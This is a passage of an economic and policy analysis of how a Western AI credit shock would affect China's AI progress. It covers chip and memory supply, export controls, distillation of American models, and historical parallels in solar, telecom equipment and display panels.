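| $8 billion | 100,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| $12 billion | 150,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| $5 billion | 62,500 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| $4 billion | 50,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |

An extra $4 billion from a state bank adds no compute overall. The company might outbid a rival for some chips, but then the rival would have fewer. The company could also lose $3 billion without any effect on its compute. Money becomes the binding constraint only when its budget falls below $4.8 billion.

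The rule works for a year or two. Over five years, China can use money to build power stations and chip factories, which its Big Fund exists to finance.

### What limits Chinese chips

Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Google's chips add to the American lead. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s between July and September, more than twice what Epoch expects Huawei to make in all of 2026.

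The tightest limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Without enough of it, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting. Before American export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies built up a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign stacks, which Epoch expects to run out this year. It estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 get their memory from these sources:

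| Memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese-made HBM. CXMT, China's main memory maker, is expanding from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to perhaps 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China could supply that year would cost more than $40 billion and bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

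Manufacturing the processors is difficult too. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does. Huawei can compensate by making each processor larger, but larger processors are more likely to have defects. Epoch doubts that China will have its own advanced printing machines before 2030. The software is also immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

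Buyers are behaving as if chips were scarce. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue this year, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, and Chinese factories can barely keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Tencent has also paid early for computing power, which customers seldom do for something they can easily get.

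But $12 billion is less than a tenth of what Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend. The rest has to pay for buildings, networks, other Chinese designers' chips, foreign chips and perhaps data centers abroad. Money still matters for some of these, so more of it could help China.

### What Washington allows

American licensing decisions can change China's chip supply faster than Chinese factories can. The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022, then loosened them in January 2026 by letting companies apply for licenses to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100 but has more memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips, which would provide more compute than Huawei will produce this year. Three million chips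 would have exceeded what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Few of the H200 chips arrived at first. By July more Chinese buyers had licenses, but deliveries were still negligible and both governments were scrutinizing the trade (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the American export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

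Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-center products in the quarter to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Sales at that rate would add 320,000 chips a year to China's supply, equal to more than a third of Huawei's output.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A Chinese company that received a new state loan in December therefore could not spend it on H200s from Nvidia.

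### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. As of April 2026, American rules generally allowed this, with limits on who could use the chips and how. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture investor Wing, the rules on buying chips for use abroad tightened on May 31, when licensing began to cover buyers with a Chinese parent company. The change may not affect a company that rents chips from a foreign owner, since it doesn't buy them.

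About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, a Chinese company could rent 880,000 of them, as many as Huawei will make in 2026, for about $15 billion a year. ByteDance's September loan would pay for almost two years of this rental.

No company could quickly find that many available chips, and Washington might step in if one tried. But extra money would help Chinese laboratories most if they used it to rent chips. They would need dollars or another foreign currency, which they get partly from Western banks, so a Western credit shock could make renting somewhat harder. But it might also make chips cheaper to rent.

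### Power is not China's problem

The 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make in 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts at Horinger's rate of 2.1 kilowatts each, plus some for cooling. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Much of that was solar, which produces nothing at night, but even a small fraction of the new capacity would be enough to run the chips. Many Chinese data centers are also half empty, with power already connected.

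Most Chinese companies are limited by the supply of good chips, which supports Webster's view that chips are China's key bottleneck. Electricity is plentiful, and money matters mainly for renting chips abroad. If Beijing doubled its lending for AI in 2027, Huawei would still be short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### What limits the United States

American companies can buy far more AI chips, but they too have to wait for them because demand still exceeds supply. A memory shortage is also pushing Nvidia to reduce the memory in next year's flagship chip.

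Many sites are short of electricity as well, and the November votes against data centers have made new permits harder to get.

UBS considers about 30% of 2028 capacity at risk from construction pauses. If none of that capacity opened on time, companies that had planned 100 units of new compute for 2028 could build only 70, even with unlimited credit. The effect of a credit shock would then depend on which sites lost their funding.

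| Units that lenders will still fund | Units built if money goes to sites that are ready | Units built if ready and unready sites lose equally |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 70 | 56 |
| 60 | 60 | 42 |

In the middle row, lenders withdraw a fifth of the money. If they withdraw it from sites with no permit or power connection, the country loses nothing it could have built by 2028. If they withdraw it from all sites equally, it loses 14 units, because money promised to a site stuck in a planning dispute isn't available for a finished building elsewhere.

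Real lenders would probably fall between the two cases, closer to the better one, because they already prefer finished projects. Hyperscalers could also buy some of the ready sites that lost their loans.

### When would lost credit change the ratio?

The compute ratio would fall most if lenders abandoned sites that already had permits, power and chips on order. Many of the sites due to open in 2027 fit this description, since construction usually starts only after the main permits are in place. If a developer's bridge loan expired in March 2027 with the building half finished, that year's models could have less compute, whereas losing the loan for a site waiting for a grid connection in 2030 would not affect those models.

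A cancelled chip order also matters less while chips are scarce. If CoreWeave cancels 50,000 chips and Microsoft has the electricity to run them, Microsoft will probably take them and the American total will stay the same. If a buyer in Europe or the Gulf takes them, the American total will fall, but China's won't rise. Chip production would fall only if customers cancelled more chips than Nvidia could sell to others.

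By these standards, the squeeze of autumn 2026 was too small to change the ratio noticeably. Even six months without AI junk bonds would affect only a small part of the buildout, including some sites that could not have opened on time anyway. Closing the bond market to the hyperscalers for all of 2027 would be far more serious. They could not cut spending by nearly 30% just by dropping sites without permits, because much of their 2027 spending is on chips for nearly finished buildings.

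## How would an American credit shock spread to China?

A credit shock big enough to slow American AI construction would also affect China, even though few Chinese companies borrow in American markets. It would slow Chinese AI in some ways and help it in others. Much of the harm would fall on exporters and shareholders, whose losses would have little effect on the gap between American and Chinese models.

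The timings and strengths in this table are rough judgments. The first four channels hurt China and the other five help it.

| Channel | Do American export controls block it? | Time to act | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer orders for Chinese suppliers | No | 3–6 months | Almost none |
| Weaker exports and growth | No | 6–12 months | Widens it a little, or more in a deep recession |
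| Falling shares and foreign withdrawals | No | Days for shares, a year or more for laboratories | Widens it a little |
| Fewer American advances to learn from | No | 6–12 months | Cancels part of any narrowing |
| Freed memory and factory capacity | Mostly | 6–12 months | Almost none |
| Cheaper rented compute abroad | Partly | Weeks | Narrows it somewhat, if demand for AI falls |
| More chip sales to China | Yes, unless Washington loosens them | 6–12 months | Could narrow it more than any other channel |
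| Researchers looking for work | Mostly not | 3–12 months | Narrows it a little |
| Western customers switching to Chinese models | No | Weeks to six months | Narrows it a little |

### Lost orders and weaker exports

American data centers buy many of their optical transceivers from Chinese companies. These parts turn electrical signals into light and back, so thousands of chips can exchange data through glass fiber. Chinese companies have more than 70% of the world market, and Zhongji Innolight supplies about 80% of the 800-gigabit transceivers that Nvidia buys, according to 第一财经. About 90% of Innolight's revenue in 2025 came from abroad, as did 96% of Eoptolink's.

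If Innolight's foreign orders fell by 30%, it would lose about 10 billion of its 38 billion yuan in yearly revenue. That would hurt its owners, but it would not reduce the number of chips available to Chinese laboratories. Many of the idle production lines would be outside mainland China, since by early 2026 Innolight had about five times as much capacity abroad as at home. Chinese data centers might gain slightly, because cancelled American orders would free some of the scarce laser chips used in the fastest transceivers.

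A proposed US ban on new Chinese optical transceivers may end this trade before a credit shock does. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warns that the ban could take effect before Western suppliers have enough capacity to replace the Chinese parts, leaving American chips idle. Innolight would then have fewer American orders to lose in a credit shock.

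A general Western recession would do more damage to China than a shock confined to AI borrowers, which would hardly affect Chinese households. Exports are roughly a fifth of China's economy, and laid-off factory workers would spend less on Alibaba, while advertisers would pay for fewer ads to reach them on Douyin. Within about a year, the technology companies that fund most of China's AI buildout would have less cash. But most of them are short of chips, so they could lose some money without having to cut back on compute.

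### Falling shares and foreign money

Chinese share prices would react first. AI companies account for 42% of the value of China's stock market and 57% of its trading, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in The Straits Times. By late October, funds that invest across Asia had been selling Chinese shares for three months, but they still held an unusually large amount and could sell many more. Pan has warned of this kind of spillover.

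The STAR50 crash suggests that large companies can keep building when share prices fall. A credit shock would also make the foreign banks that supplied about a third of ByteDance's dollar loan less willing to lend. Chinese banks could probably cover that third, since the state has ample dollars.

Laboratories that lose money and cannot rely on a parent company are more exposed. DeepSeek raised enough in 2026 to get through a bad year, and perhaps several, but a laboratory that had planned to raise money in early 2027 could be in trouble by the end of that year.

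### Learning from American models

Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones, so slower American progress could slow them too. One way they learn is distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. A laboratory sends a strong model millions of questions, collects the answers and any written reasoning it can get, and trains its own model to produce similar text.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports the effect of this on a small version of Meta's Llama model, which at first solved fewer than 1% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on questions and final answers raised that to 3%, while training on the written reasoning of American models raised it to between 52% and 55%. The gain was much smaller on a harder mathematics test, where the best result was 16%, compared with 11% from final answers alone.

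Skills that a model learns by distillation, or copying another model's outputs, also tend to fail on long tasks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The distilled model has seen the other model do things right but has had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and can never recover from an error finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A distilled model can therefore score well on short benchmarks and still do poorly on work that takes a day.

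### How much do Chinese laboratories depend on it?

The US government thinks Chinese AI companies depend heavily on distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI called it "the critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, based on the scale and sophistication of the companies' distillation campaigns.

The scale of distillation is large. In February, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. It later attributed more than 151 million to Alibaba between May and July, 23 million to Moonshot, and 12 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), which gives these figures, notes that they do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole relies on distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusations "groundless."

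Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who trains open models, was less impressed by the February figures. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). That was enough to improve the last stage of training, but he did not think it was crucial. He also doubted that anyone could work out its effect on the lag in months. On his assumptions about the length of each exchange, Alibaba's summer total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so his judgment may be out of date.

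*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes a stronger case that Chinese laboratories could manage without distillation. The biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's outputs are of little use at this stage. Distilled examples give the model a good start, but DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that it could train a reasoning model without them, though less efficiently. Chinese experts could also write the examples, at a higher price.

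Chinese laboratories might struggle at first to replace the data they get by distilling American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, based partly on visits to most of the leading laboratories, reports that China has no real equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write training data. It predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback, mainly for independent laboratories such as Moonshot, because Alibaba and ByteDance have data from their other businesses. The argument is reasonable, but it rested partly on Anthropic not having caught the big companies distilling its models. Anthropic has since attributed more distillation exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company.

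Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute, though not ten times less. Savings can be larger for a narrow skill. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Zhipu, for example, distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models.

There may soon be better evidence. Anthropic believes that new defenses have cut the data distillers can collect from Claude by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models trained in 2027 are still only about six months behind, Chinese labs probably did not need that data very much. The test will be imperfect because those labs can still query models from OpenAI and Google.

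Chinese laboratories also learn from published research and from knowing that something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, and several other laboratories had their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, seven months after its release. Epoch AI doubts that this favors China much, since American companies read Chinese papers too. China produces many of those papers. In a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. MiniMax and Zhipu also still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they cannot copy everything.

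### What slower American progress would do

A credit shock would reduce the amount of new research and the number of new models, but existing ones would remain. Suppose American laboratories normally make 12 months of progress in a year, a shock cuts that to nine, and China starts six months behind. The resulting gap depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American laboratories.

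| Share of Chinese progress that comes from following | Chinese progress in the year | Gap at the end, in months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 |
| One-third | 11 months | 4 |
| Two-thirds | 10 months | 5 |
| All | 9 months | 6 |

Nobody has measured the share, but one-third is more plausible than none or all. Chinese laboratories would also slow down later than American ones, since they would still be learning from models released before the shock. The gap might therefore narrow quickly at first and then widen a little. If American laboratories ran short of cash and released their best models early, Chinese laboratories could start copying them sooner.

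### Spare memory, but not the right kind

In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) attributes the worldwide memory shortage to AI demand and sees a risk of overcapacity later. If American companies cancelled orders, SK Hynix and Samsung would have spare high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei lacks, but export controls forbid them to sell it to China. TSMC likewise could not use its spare production lines to make advanced AI chips for Huawei. Smugglers might find more HBM to buy, but this would help China only slightly.

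China could legally buy more ordinary memory, which goes into about half of Huawei's AI chips, and pay less for it. HBM might get cheaper on the gray market too. That would help, because chip prices have been rising. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan ($37,000). At that price, Nvidia's B300 does roughly six times as many calculations per dollar as the 950DT, rather than the 3.4 times in Epoch's comparison, which assumed a price of about $20,000. But cheaper memory would mostly save Chinese companies money, and they aren't short of money.

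A memory slump could even slow China's own production of HBM. According to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026), CXMT, China's main memory maker, is earning much more because of the shortage and so has more to spend on HBM. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's AI memory chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a 25% yield, CXMT has to process 2.8 times as much silicon as SK Hynix for the same number of working chips. In late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). If memory prices collapsed, the state would probably replace CXMT's lost profits, but CXMT would still need time to solve its technical problems.

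### Cheaper chips to rent

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries within weeks, and American rules have generally allowed it. If the price fell from $2 an hour to $1.50, they could rent a third more chips for the same money.

A credit shock might not make chips cheaper to rent. If lenders stop funding new data centers while demand for AI holds steady, chips become scarcer and rents rise. Rents would fall only if customers also cut back, as they might in a general recession, or if bankrupt neoclouds lost their tenants. Chinese laboratories would be competing with Google and Microsoft for those chips. Even so, renting is one of the few ways China could quickly get more frontier compute from a Western slump.

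### Would Washington sell China more chips?

The channel that could help China most is American chip exports, which depend on a political decision. When chips are scarce, American AI companies have a reason to oppose Nvidia's sales to China, because each chip sold there is one that an American company cannot have. In a glut, they would no longer have that reason. Chipmakers would have unsold stock, falling profits and a willing customer in China, and they could tell Congress that exports would save American jobs.

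Washington loosened its rules on chip sales to China in January 2026, even though chips were in short supply. A glut could lead to the million H200 sales that those rules might have allowed, which would give China more compute than Huawei produces in a year.

The January rule also gives a rough idea of the timing. Shipments were still negligible in July and became substantial only in the following quarter, so it took more than six months for many chips to reach Chinese data centers. If approval came half a year into a credit shock, the chips might arrive a year after the shock began.

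A credit shock may never lead to more Nvidia chips reaching China. Nvidia stopped shipping to China in November, and Beijing has its own reasons to keep Chinese companies buying from Huawei. After a setback to its own AI industry, the American government might also be especially unwilling to help China catch up. Chatham House expected this when it predicted tighter export controls after a crash.

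### Researchers looking for work

Layoffs at American laboratories would leave some very good researchers looking for work, many of them born in China. A laid-off worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the country. Export controls limit what technical information people can take with them, but do not stop them from changing jobs.

Still, laboratories would probably cut other staff first, and hyperscalers would hire many of those laid off. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A few dozen people who know how to manage the largest training runs could spare a Chinese laboratory months of mistakes, but American companies would try hardest to keep those people.

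### Customers who switch to Chinese models

Companies trying to save money could replace American models with Chinese ones, as many already have. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs concluded that no American open model offers the same combination of price and performance.

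Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only when an outside developer noticed.

Usage figures support the same conclusion. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). American models accounted for 33%. OpenRouter attracts people who compare models, so China's share of the whole market is surely much lower.

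Chinese laboratories would earn very little if many customers switched to their models. Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models on American servers and have paid the developers nothing. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business moved to these Chinese companies at American prices, their AI revenue would double. At the DeepSeek price that Allison quotes, roughly a ninetieth of Anthropic's, the same move would raise their AI revenue by about 1%.

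American laboratories would lose the full tenth just when lenders and shareholders had become cautious. Switching would therefore narrow the gap mainly by leaving the laboratories with less to spend on compute. Google could absorb such a loss easily, but OpenAI would find it harder.

The committee chairs worry that customers will find the models hard to replace. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models could take years. They compare the models to Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion program to remove. But DoorDash said it would need about six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system, and could drop most of the others almost at once. If customers can switch that easily, many might return to American models after a shock.

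Chip controls do not affect American use of Chinese models, because they restrict exports to China, not imports from it. Washington could ban the models' use, and the chairs want to keep them out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. According to the chairs, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new licenses already require large users to negotiate separate terms.

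### Could Chinese lending make up for the harm?

China responded very quickly to the 2008 financial crisis. Eight weeks after Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, Beijing announced a stimulus program of 4 trillion yuan, about an eighth of China's annual economic output. Banks made about 9.6 trillion yuan of new loans in 2009, roughly twice as much as the year before. Exports fell by 16% that year, but the economy grew by about 9%.

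The central government paid for less than a third of the stimulus program, and local governments borrowed much of the rest through companies they owned. By the end of 2010, China's national auditor had counted 10.7 trillion yuan of local government debt. Steel and cement makers had built far more capacity than they needed. Some of the loans still burden the banks and cities that would have to pay for a new stimulus.

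Beijing can still act quickly. In September 2022 the State Council approved an interest subsidy for companies buying new equipment, and five agencies issued the operating rules 20 days later, as Liu describes. The central bank refinanced each loan in full through a 200 billion yuan facility, and the borrower's interest rate could fall to 0.7% or less. Even so, only 157 billion yuan of that facility was outstanding at the end of 2023, and only 256 billion of a separate 400 billion yuan technology facility. Banks had to bear any losses, as they do now.

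China could afford to protect its AI companies alone. If the market for new shares closed, they would have to replace perhaps 250 billion yuan a year in funding, which is under 2% of what Chinese banks lend annually. State funds could buy shares in the laboratories that banks turned down. Protecting the whole economy from a Western recession would cost far more, and China's banks and local governments are much weaker than they were in 2008.

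China's 2008 stimulus worked quickly because the country had idle workers and could make its own steel and cement. Export losses would again leave workers and factories idle, and new loans could put them back to work. Loans could not do the same for laboratories waiting for chips, because China has no stock of unused frontier chips or HBM. A rush of lending for data centers could therefore produce more of the half-empty buildings that regulators have only recently tried to stop.

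## Have state-financed rivals gained from past Western downturns?

Rivals with steadier funding have gained from other countries' slumps. Chinese companies came to dominate solar panels after the 2008 financial crisis, and Huawei became the largest maker of telecom equipment after the 2001 crash crippled its North American competitors. South Korean companies overtook Japanese ones in display panels and memory chips by investing when others could not. But state credit was only part of the reason, and the South Korean companies were private conglomerates.

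### Solar panels after 2008

Chinese and Taiwanese companies made 20% of the world's solar cells in 2006 and 44% in 2008, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *China's output of solar cells jumps to 44 percent of world total*. China alone made about 33% in 2008 and 57% in 2011.

Many Western solar manufacturers failed in those years. Platzer's 2012 report for Congress, *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing*, counts at least eight American solar factories that closed in 2011, five of them less than five years old. Panel prices fell by more than half that year. Evergreen Solar and Solyndra went bankrupt in the United States, as did Solon and Q-Cells in Germany. Between the end of 2008 and the end of 2013, the number of German solar companies fell from 62 to 40 and their workforce from 32,000 to 11,000, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

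Meanwhile, Chinese state banks were promising large loans to solar companies. Mercom Capital's *Loans and Credit Agreements Involving Chinese Banks to Chinese Solar Companies* (2011) counts almost $41 billion in loans and credit announced since the start of 2010, about $30.5 billion of it from China Development Bank. American manufacturers told their government that this cheap credit let Chinese rivals sell below cost.

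But most of the state financing was in credit lines, which are offers to lend up to a limit, and the companies hardly used them. By the end of 2010, Suntech, Yingli, Trina and JA Solar had lines worth $22.8 billion from China Development Bank and had drawn about $410 million, or less than 2%, according to figures in Eco-Business' *Chinese renewable companies slow to tap $47 billion credit*. The loans weren't especially cheap either. Most had interest rates between 2.5% and 8.5%, while Solyndra, which had a $535 million loan guarantee from the US government, paid about 6% on average.

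An unused credit line can still be worth a lot in a crisis. The wafer maker LDK Solar had more than $1 billion of debt due within a year, and investors feared that it would have to sell a factory. LDK's shares rose almost 15% in a day when China Development Bank offered it 60 billion yuan ($8.95 billion), according to Eco-Business' *LDK Solar’s shares rise almost 15 percent*. Loans to suppliers may also have helped the panel makers. Ru and Yang (2024), in *Government Credit and International Trade*, matched the bank's loans with Chinese customs records. They found that when the bank lent to industries at the top of a supply chain, the Chinese companies that bought from those industries exported more, at lower prices. American companies in the same industries as these exporters lost business, while American companies that used the imports gained.

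City governments probably mattered more than the national bank. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese cities that subsidized solar power with cities that had been developing similarly but never subsidized it. Solar patents rose by 64% in the subsidizing cities. Using a model of the whole industry, they estimate that city subsidies, which only 43 of 358 cities offered, account for half of the fall in solar prices and 38% of revenue growth. That is a large effect for so few cities, but it leaves most of the revenue growth to other causes.

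The timing also counts against crediting the slump. China's output at least doubled every year for seven years up to 2010 (Roney 2011), so its rise began well before the crisis. On the figures above, the combined Chinese and Taiwanese share grew by 12 percentage points a year from 2006 to 2008, while China's own share grew by only 8 points a year from 2008 to 2011. Growth of 12 points a year couldn't have lasted long, so the slump may still have helped, but the figures show no sudden jump.

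The slump also hurt Chinese manufacturers, because they exported about 95% of their panels and European governments were cutting the subsidies that paid for them. IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China* describes how Beijing responded by creating a domestic market. This new demand may have helped the industry more than the credit lines did, since loans are of little use to manufacturers that can't sell their panels.

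### What happened to Suntech

Suntech, once the world's largest solar panel maker and worth $16 billion at its peak, failed to repay $541 million of bonds in March 2013. Chinese banks had reportedly lent its main subsidiary another 7.1 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion), and eight of them asked a court in Wuxi to put the subsidiary into bankruptcy, according to Wang and Chen's *Suntech Power*. The foreign bondholders had no say in the Chinese proceedings because they had lent to the parent company. A month later LDK partly defaulted on a $24 million bond, Asian Legal Business (2013) reports, although China Development Bank had offered it more than 300 times as much.

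The Chinese state did not protect its leading solar companies for very long, and foreign investors had paid for some of the factories. But China made more than 60% of the world's solar panels in 2013, even as the number of Chinese makers fell from 300 to fewer than 100. Most of the capacity stayed in China after bankruptcies changed who owned the factories.

### Telecom equipment after 2001

In 1999 the American company Lucent was the world's largest maker of telecom equipment, with revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 employees. By 2002 its revenue had fallen to $12 billion. In 2001 it lost $16.1 billion, more than all the profits it had ever made, according to American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?*. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. The Canadian company Nortel fell in value from $136 billion to $14 billion in under two and a half years and filed for bankruptcy in January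 2009.

A 1996 law opened American local telephone service to competition, and by the end of 1999 more than 2,000 new phone companies had raised $82 billion. Lucent and Nortel sold them large amounts of equipment on credit. A supplier that sells $100 million of switches on credit can report the sale at once, but if the customer fails, the supplier loses the $100 million and next year's order. Most of the new phone companies failed. Chip companies that invest in the AI laboratories buying their chips are taking a similar risk.

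Huawei also offered its customers credit, but the money came from Chinese state banks. China Development Bank agreed in December 2004 to lend up to $10 billion to buyers of Huawei's equipment. It raised the limit to $30 billion in September 2009, six months after arranging $15 billion for Huawei's neighbor ZTE, according to Light Reading (2009). China Daily (2011) reported that the Brazilian phone company Tele Norte Leste got a seven-year loan at about 4% when Brazilian companies were paying 5.99% on average to borrow dollars. On a $500 million order, that difference would save about $10 million a year. Over seven years, the saving would be worth as much as a 14% discount if the customer repaid the whole loan at the end.

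China Development Bank sometimes lent more because the West was in trouble. When it raised ZTE's credit limit to $20 billion in December 2012, it cited the uncertain American recovery and Europe's debt crisis, and said the money could help ZTE strengthen its position abroad (Converge Digest, *China Development Bank Extends US$20 Billion to ZTE for Vendor Financing*, 2012). This is the closest any of these cases comes to the behavior that people fear in AI.

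By about 2020, Huawei and ZTE together had 38% of the world market, according to *How China's Mercantilist Policies Have Undermined Global Innovation* (2020), a paper from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors a tougher line on China. The paper cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support over 25 years, including $46.3 billion in credit.

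As in solar, much of that credit may have gone unused. In CIOL's *Huawei rejects Eximbank chief's China aid claim*, Huawei spokesman Bill Plummer said that China Development Bank had lent Huawei's customers only $2.99 billion since 2005, while Huawei's sales over the same period exceeded $110 billion. That would be less than 3% of sales. The head of the US Export-Import Bank stood by his view that the credit line had contributed to Huawei's growth. Huawei had reason to play the loans down, but credit on that scale seems unlikely to explain most of its success.

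### Did Huawei bring down Lucent?

Chinese state finance probably didn't cause Lucent's decline. Lucent had lost more than two-thirds of its revenue two years before Huawei signed its first large agreement with China Development Bank. In a 2019 interview with Marketplace, former Lucent official Thomas Lauria blamed deregulation for both the boom and the bust. Wang Jianzhou, who ran China Mobile, one of the industry's largest customers, blamed bad acquisitions and the pursuit of short-term profit, according to Light Reading. *American Affairs* also cites decades of American antitrust cases as a cause. It argues that Nortel or Lucent would probably have survived without Chinese competition. That is possible, but both were already much weaker by 2004.

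Huawei had other advantages. The Chinese government reserved most of the home market for Chinese suppliers and made foreign companies share technology in return for access to the rest. American prosecutors and several competitors have accused Huawei of stealing designs. Plummer said the company had also had "a lot of luck," because established companies went bust while it was young and it could hire many of their best people.

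Ericsson, a Swedish company, was the first to gain from Lucent's collapse. Its sales fell by 45% between 1999 and 2003, while Lucent's fell by 78%. A bank and the Wallenberg family controlled most of Ericsson's votes and were prepared to take losses, so it cut its research staff by much less than its sales had fallen. These private owners supported the company through the slump much as a state bank would have. Ericsson led the industry until Huawei overtook it about a decade later.

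According to ITIF, Huawei and ZTE still trailed Ericsson and Nokia in patent quality and in accepted contributions to the 5G standard, even with 38% of the market. ITIF argues that Chinese policy holds back innovation, so it may underrate Huawei's technology. But if its assessment is right, the Chinese companies won customers several years before they caught up technically.

### Mathews and the crystal cycle

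The flat-panel industry, which makes the screens in laptops and televisions, goes through regular booms and busts that it calls the crystal cycle. Display Daily's *Is the crystal cycle broken?* describes the steps. When panel prices rise, companies raise money and build factories. The new factories produce too many panels, so prices fall and investment stops. Demand then catches up with supply, and prices rise again.

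John Mathews, a management scholar at Macquarie University, studied the first four of these cycles in *Strategy and the crystal cycle* (2005) and found that new companies had successfully entered the industry only during downturns. A factory takes a year or two to build, so a company that starts building in a boom often opens in the next glut. One that starts in a slump can buy machines from suppliers who are short of orders, hire engineers other companies have laid off, and open when panels are scarce. But it needs enough money to spend heavily while every producer is losing money.

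Japanese companies made nearly all the world's large flat panels in the early 1990s. *Exploiting Opportunities during the Flat Panel Display Downturns* (2009), an industry blog post, reports that South Korea's Samsung and LG acquired the technology in the 1993–94 downturn. Taiwanese companies entered in later slumps. South Korea passed Japan within about a decade. NEC closed its panel plant in 2009, Sony sold its panel business to Samsung in 2011, and Taiwan's Foxconn bought Sharp in 2016. Orient Display's *China’s Panel Industry Is Now the World’s Largest*, which gives these dates, reports that mainland China then overtook every other producer at an "astronomical" cost.

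Mathews's finding covers only companies that succeeded. Others may have tried to enter during a slump and run out of money.

### Qimonda and Elpida

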